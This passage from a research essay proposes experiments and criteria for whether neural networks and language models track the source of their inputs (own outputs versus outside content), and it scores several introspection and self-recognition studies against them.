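Comparisons between language models can't settle this, because larger models usually differ in more than size. They are often trained on more data, including more human talk about sources, and post-trained differently. An apparent improvement in source monitoring can also be an improvement in another skill, such as copying. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, the smallest Gemma's predicted accuracy on supplied words was already 91% on single-reply trials where it had copied the word correctly, which means that much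 of its disadvantage there came from copying errors.

Large size is not sufficient either. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result on concept injection across several injection settings, although the model has 15 times as many parameters as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, which sometimes succeeds at such tests. The test required the model to name the concept as well as detect the injection, so the model might still have detected some injections without naming the concept correctly.

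### An experiment that separates size from task demand

An experimenter would have to vary network size and the demands of the task independently to separate their effects. The experimenter could train recurrent networks with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 hidden units on the worked example, with observations that are right 90% of the time. The guesses would be right 90%, 80% or 60% of the time, so knowing the source would improve accuracy by 0, 5 or 15 percentage points. None of the networks would see human text or a source label. With 20 seeds for each of the 12 combinations, the experiment would need 240 runs. If all 20 runs of a combination failed, the upper limit on *p* for that combination would be 14%.

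The main measure would be the share of the possible gain that each network achieves on disagreements. When using the source offers no gain, the experimenter would instead alter the source information in the hidden state and see whether the answers change. If task demand determines whether networks use the source, networks of every size should use it when it offers a gain of 15 points and ignore it when it offers none. If size determines this, only the larger networks should use the source, even when it offers 15 points. Larger size could also make up for lower demand, so that large networks learn to use the source for a gain of 5 points while small ones need 15.

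Zhao and colleagues found this kind of trade-off for another skill. They retrained language models with half a billion parameters on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 random restarts for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models failed to answer in the right format. With 10%, the models split into two distinct groups, one that succeeded and one that failed, and with more than 20%, all succeeded. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently succeeded with 10%. A larger share of relevant training data could have much the same effect on the smaller models as extra size.

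The experiment would also have to control for training time. Training every network for the same number of steps may favour large ones, which often learn in fewer steps, but using the same amount of computation for each may leave the large ones undertrained. The experimenter could train each network until its loss stops falling, then continue for several times as long to check for a late improvement. Testing the effect of human language would require separately comparing networks of the same size trained with and without text in which people discuss where their information came from.

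## What a positive result would have to show

A network can appear to track sources when it is only reading a label, responding to content, or carrying a trace of the source that it never uses. Anyone who claims that a task loss alone produced source monitoring has to rule out these explanations.

### The requirements

1. Nothing in the inputs, target outputs, reward or pretraining text identifies the source. If something does, the network may have read a label or learned from the way people talk about sources.
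2. The same content comes from both sources, so that the network can't succeed by responding to what an item is instead of where it came from.
3. A probe decodes *S* for content that is new to the probe. It does better than a probe of an untrained network, which shows what traces any network would hold, and better than a control probe trained on shuffled labels, which shows what the method scores when there is nothing to find.
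4. Changing the source signal inside the network changes the behaviour that should depend on source, but not the network's memory of the content. This excludes information that the network holds without using, and it excludes general damage.
5. Networks do not depend on such a signal after training in which the source has no value. If they do, source tracking may be a by-product of learning the task.
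6. The result holds across many seeds under a rule that the experimenter fixed in advance, which excludes a lucky run or an analysis chosen to fit the results.

An experimenter can check for accidental labels by training a simple classifier to predict *S* from the items as they arrive, without the rest of the episode. The classifier should do no better than chance.

The control probe matters because chance isn't always 50%. Wu and Xiao trained a probe to detect corrupted echoes. It was 91% accurate, and 87% accurate on a type of corruption absent from its training, but a control probe with shuffled labels reached 66%. Testing on new content also carries a risk. Wu and Xiao's agents performed at about chance in contexts they had never encountered, because each context had its own input unit and training had never activated the new ones. The test should therefore use content that the network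 has encountered in training but the probe has not.

*From Simulation to Enaction* illustrates why decoding is not enough. The researchers could decode a chat model's uncertainty about the next word from its activity, but shifting the activity along that representation hardly changed the uncertainty. Shifting it along a different representation, of how surprising the latest word had been, did change the uncertainty.

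The same paper shows why networks trained without a reward for source tracking are a necessary comparison. Chat models were more certain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, this difference was absent after pretraining and appeared after further training on replies the model had not written. *S* was constant in that training, so the loss did not reward the model for recognising its own words. The researchers suggest that predictable input already makes a model more certain, and that chat training may amplify this.

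### Self, or just channel A

Even without an obvious label, a network might identify an item's source by the route the item took, or by how closely the item resembles what the network usually produces. In ordinary episodes, either rule may give the same answers as a record of what the network actually produced.

Two tests can separate these possibilities. In a replay test, the experimenter sends the network's own past outputs through the channel that normally carries outside content. In a copy test, the experimenter sends the outputs of an identical copy through the channel that normally carries the network's own. The copy needs different clues, because with the same inputs and no noise, its outputs would be identical to the network's.

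The table shows the expected verdicts if the network starts each episode with a blank memory.

| What arrives | Judging by channel | Judging by resemblance | Judging by its own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's guess from this episode, through the outside channel | Outside | Self | Self |
| The network's output from an earlier episode, through the outside channel | Outside | Self | Outside |
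| A copy's guess, through the network's own channel | Self | Self | Outside |

If "self" means that the network produced the item in this episode, only the record gives the right verdict in all three cases.

Some published experiments come close to these tests. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports one in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 read answers to 20 prompts, written by itself and by four other chat models. It was most certain about the next word in its own answers, even when they appeared in the user's turn. Its certainty depended on how much the text resembled its own writing, or simply on how predictable the text was, and not on the channel it came through.

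The prefill experiment by Wang and colleagues was effectively a copy test, because the model had written the inserted text itself in a separate conversation. When that text imitated its natural replies, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never identified it as inserted.

Each of Wu and Xiao's agents exchanges messages with a partner, and an echo channel that carries only the agent's own messages labels them as its own. In five training runs, Wu and Xiao removed this label, so an agent's own message and its partner's arrived in two unmarked slots in random order. Altering the agent's own message in this feedback raised the agent's chance of speaking next by 23.5 percentage points, while altering the partner's message raised it by 7.0. The agents had evidently learned to tell the messages apart, though not perfectly. But the partners were separate networks and could have learned different codes, which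 may have given the agents a cue. Replacing the agent's own message with one from a copy of the agent would remove that cue.

### An experiment with two claims

The earlier example with two claims, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, can be turned into a complete experiment. Each episode concerns one of 40 objects, which is on the left or the right.

1. The network sees two symbols. Whether they match points to one side, and this pointer is right 60% of the time. Neither symbol is informative alone, so the network has to compute its guess.
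2. The network outputs its guess, and the task loss scores whether it is right.
3. The guess returns as input, along with a claim from a display that is right 90% of the time. The two claims have the same form and use the same input units, in random order.
4. After a delay, a signal indicates whether the display was faulty. In the 20% of episodes with a fault, the reliabilities are swapped. The network therefore can't settle on the display's claim early and forget the rest.
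5. The network names a side. In some episodes it instead has to indicate whether the two claims agreed, which tests its memory of the content.

The loss depends only on these answers. To recognise its own claim, the network has to compare the returned claims with what it retains of its guess. When the claims agree, the network can't identify the source this way, but it doesn't need to.

The experimenter trains 20 networks on this task and 20 on a version in which both claims always have a 90% chance of being right, so knowing the source does not help. The experimenter then trains the probe on disagreements about 30 of the objects and tests it on the other 10.

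The experimenter then reverses or deletes the source signal during the delay. Reversing it means making each claim count as if it came from the other source. If the network stores a tag, the experimenter flips the tag. If it instead stores the displayed claim and its guess in separate places, the experimenter swaps them. Deleting the signal means replacing it with its average value. The predictions are exact for a network that has learned the task perfectly.

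| Change to the network | Accuracy on disagreements | Accuracy on agreements | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 93.1% | 90% |
| Source signal deleted | 50% | 93.1% | 75% |
| Source signal reversed | 14.3% | 93.1% | 60% |
| Random change of the same size | 85.7% | 93.1% | 90% |

A network that gets only 80% of disagreements right should fall to 20% after reversal. Cases where the claims agree serve as a control. Answers in these cases should stay the same, but they would change if the experimenter had altered a signal for "left" instead of one for the source. Answers about whether the claims agreed should also stay the same.

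In the networks for which the source has no value, accuracy on disagreements is 50% whatever they do, so the experimenter has to count how often reversal changes the answer. A few of these networks may well depend on the source, because they have to break ties somehow, and favoring their own guess works as well as favoring the first claim. The rule should allow for this. It might require that reversal changes most answers on disagreements in at least 15 of the 20 networks rewarded for tracking the source, and in at most 5 of the other 20. If both kinds of training were equally likely to produce such networks, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

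Two results would count against the claim. If the rewarded networks stay at 50% on disagreements while networks with a source label reach 85.7%, the task loss did not produce source tracking in this setting. If the other 20 networks depend on the source just as often, the reward was not the cause. If reversal lowers accuracy only to 50%, the change has probably erased the signal instead of reversing it, and the intervention needs more work. A network that stays at 85.7% after reversal does not refute the claim either. It can't reach that score without source information, so the experimenter must have altered the wrong part.

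For the copy test, the experimenter replaces the returned guess with one from a copy that saw its own pair of symbols. The informative episodes are those without a fault in which the copy's guess differs from both the network's guess and the display's claim. The display is right in 90% of these episodes. A network that relies on its own record will mistake the display's claim for its own guess, follow the copy, and be right only 10% of the time, whereas one that relies on a label the experimenter overlooked will keep following the display and stay at 90%. If the experimenter instead replays a guess from an unrelated earlier episode, the corresponding accuracies are 6.9% and 93.1%. In both tests, low accuracy is the evidence that the network compares claims with a record of what it produced.

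### How existing studies score

The table applies the requirements to five studies. "Agents" is the study by Wu and Xiao, including their version with unmarked slots. "Word pairs" is *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, and "inserted text" is the prefill study by Wang and colleagues. "Own text" is *From Simulation to Enaction*, and "injected concepts" is the study by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues.

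| Requirement | Agents | Word pairs | Inserted text | Own text | Injected concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source label, including in pretraining text | Met | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Same content from both sources | Partly met | Failed | Partly met | Failed | Met |
| Decodable on new content, beyond controls | Partly met | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Untested |
| Intervention changes behaviour but not content | Partly met | Untested | Untested | Partly met | Partly met |
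| No dependence when source has no value | Met | Untested | Untested | Failed | Untested |
| Many training runs, rule fixed in advance | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Replay or copy test | Partly met | Untested | Failed | Failed | Untested |

All four studies of language models fail the first requirement because their models learned from human text. That isn't a fault in the studies, since most of them set out to discover what existing models can do, but it means that even a perfect score couldn't show that a task loss was enough to produce source monitoring. Adding more conversations wouldn't meet the requirement about seeds either, because each model is a single training run.

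The agents come closest to a positive result, but the evidence has three gaps. The probe detected mismatches between intended and echoed messages, not the source of an item. The interventions changed the agents' inputs, so nobody has reversed a source signal inside them. An agent can also respond to a mismatch in the next step, so the task never requires it to remember an item's source. All five runs with unmarked slots succeeded, which, by the same reasoning as for null results, gives a 95% lower limit of 55% on the chance that such a run succeeds.

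Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues controlled for content best, because they could present the same concept as an image or inject it into the network. However, the network did not produce the injected concept itself.

### Whether the standard is too strict

People would fail some of these requirements. They get corrected by other people when they misjudge a source, and they rely on differences between perceived and imagined events that the equal-content requirement is designed to remove. Students who had imagined words in the speaker's voice often misjudged the source, and psychologists took these errors as evidence of how source monitoring works, not as evidence that the students weren't doing it.

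A network that separates guesses from observations by their vagueness could therefore count as monitoring sources, even without a dedicated tag. I think the requirement of equal content should apply only to the stronger claim that a network has a tag or a record. The other requirements should apply both to that claim and to the weaker claim that the network monitors sources.

A network that uses cues may be judging source, or it may just be giving vague items less weight. Singh and colleagues suggest separating a cue from what it supposedly indicates. For example, if a model seems to detect interventions by the size of its activity, researchers can test it with large activity and no intervention, and with an intervention that leaves the size unchanged. These tests show whether the model relies on that cue, but they can't by themselves settle whether it judges source, because people who mistake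 vivid imagery for perception fail such tests too.

A more informative result would show that several cues feed one internal signal and that several behaviours depend on it. If changing that signal overrides the effect of vagueness on both the agent's answers and its decisions to look again, it is reasonable to call the signal a judgement of source. The idea of source adds nothing to the explanation if each behaviour responds to its own cue.

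Two systems can also get similar scores by using different cues. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* describes how people more often mistake a word they came up with for one they perceived when the word they came up with is closely related to its partner. Such a word comes to mind easily and leaves few traces of effort. Relatedness had almost no effect on the language models' source accuracy, so the models were probably not using anything like effort as a cue.

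### Excluding cues in the input

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that a model can't pass it by using cues in its input. They support this by re-examining two studies in which models seemed to read their own internal states.

In one study, researchers sorted sentences about everyday behaviour into two groups by a model's activity, and the model learned from examples to predict the groups. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the word vectors the model takes as input, and it predicted the groups as well as the model did or better. When they instead defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the model's activity, unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would score by always naming the larger group.

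The other study asked models to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly they held a remembered fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 was right 48% of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and the false capital "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

Singh and colleagues describe one such test, in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen preferences. The model's reports of how it weighed each factor correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights from common sense.

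There are good reasons to modify this demand before applying it to source monitoring. Some philosophers hold that people know their own minds by inference, much as they know other people's. Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of self-knowledge is easier to demonstrate, but they are testing the claim that a model inspects its own states. Source monitoring, however, has always included inference from cues, so a test that ruled out every cue would exclude the human ability the term was coined to describe.

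The demand is also impossible to meet if "the input" means everything the network has received. In the two-claim experiment, an observer who saw the two symbols could compute the network's guess and identify it among the returned claims. If a network has no noise, such an observer could work out every fact about its outputs. Privileged access therefore has to be defined relative to what an observer knows. *Looking Inward* (2024), which tests whether models can predict their own behaviour, uses a relative definition. A model learns a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a second model with access to the first one's training data does not.

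For source monitoring, a fair observer would see the items when they arrive but not how the network produced its own items. In the two-claim experiment, this observer sees two claims in random order and can't get more than 50% of disagreements right. A network that reaches 85.7% must have kept some information from earlier in the episode.
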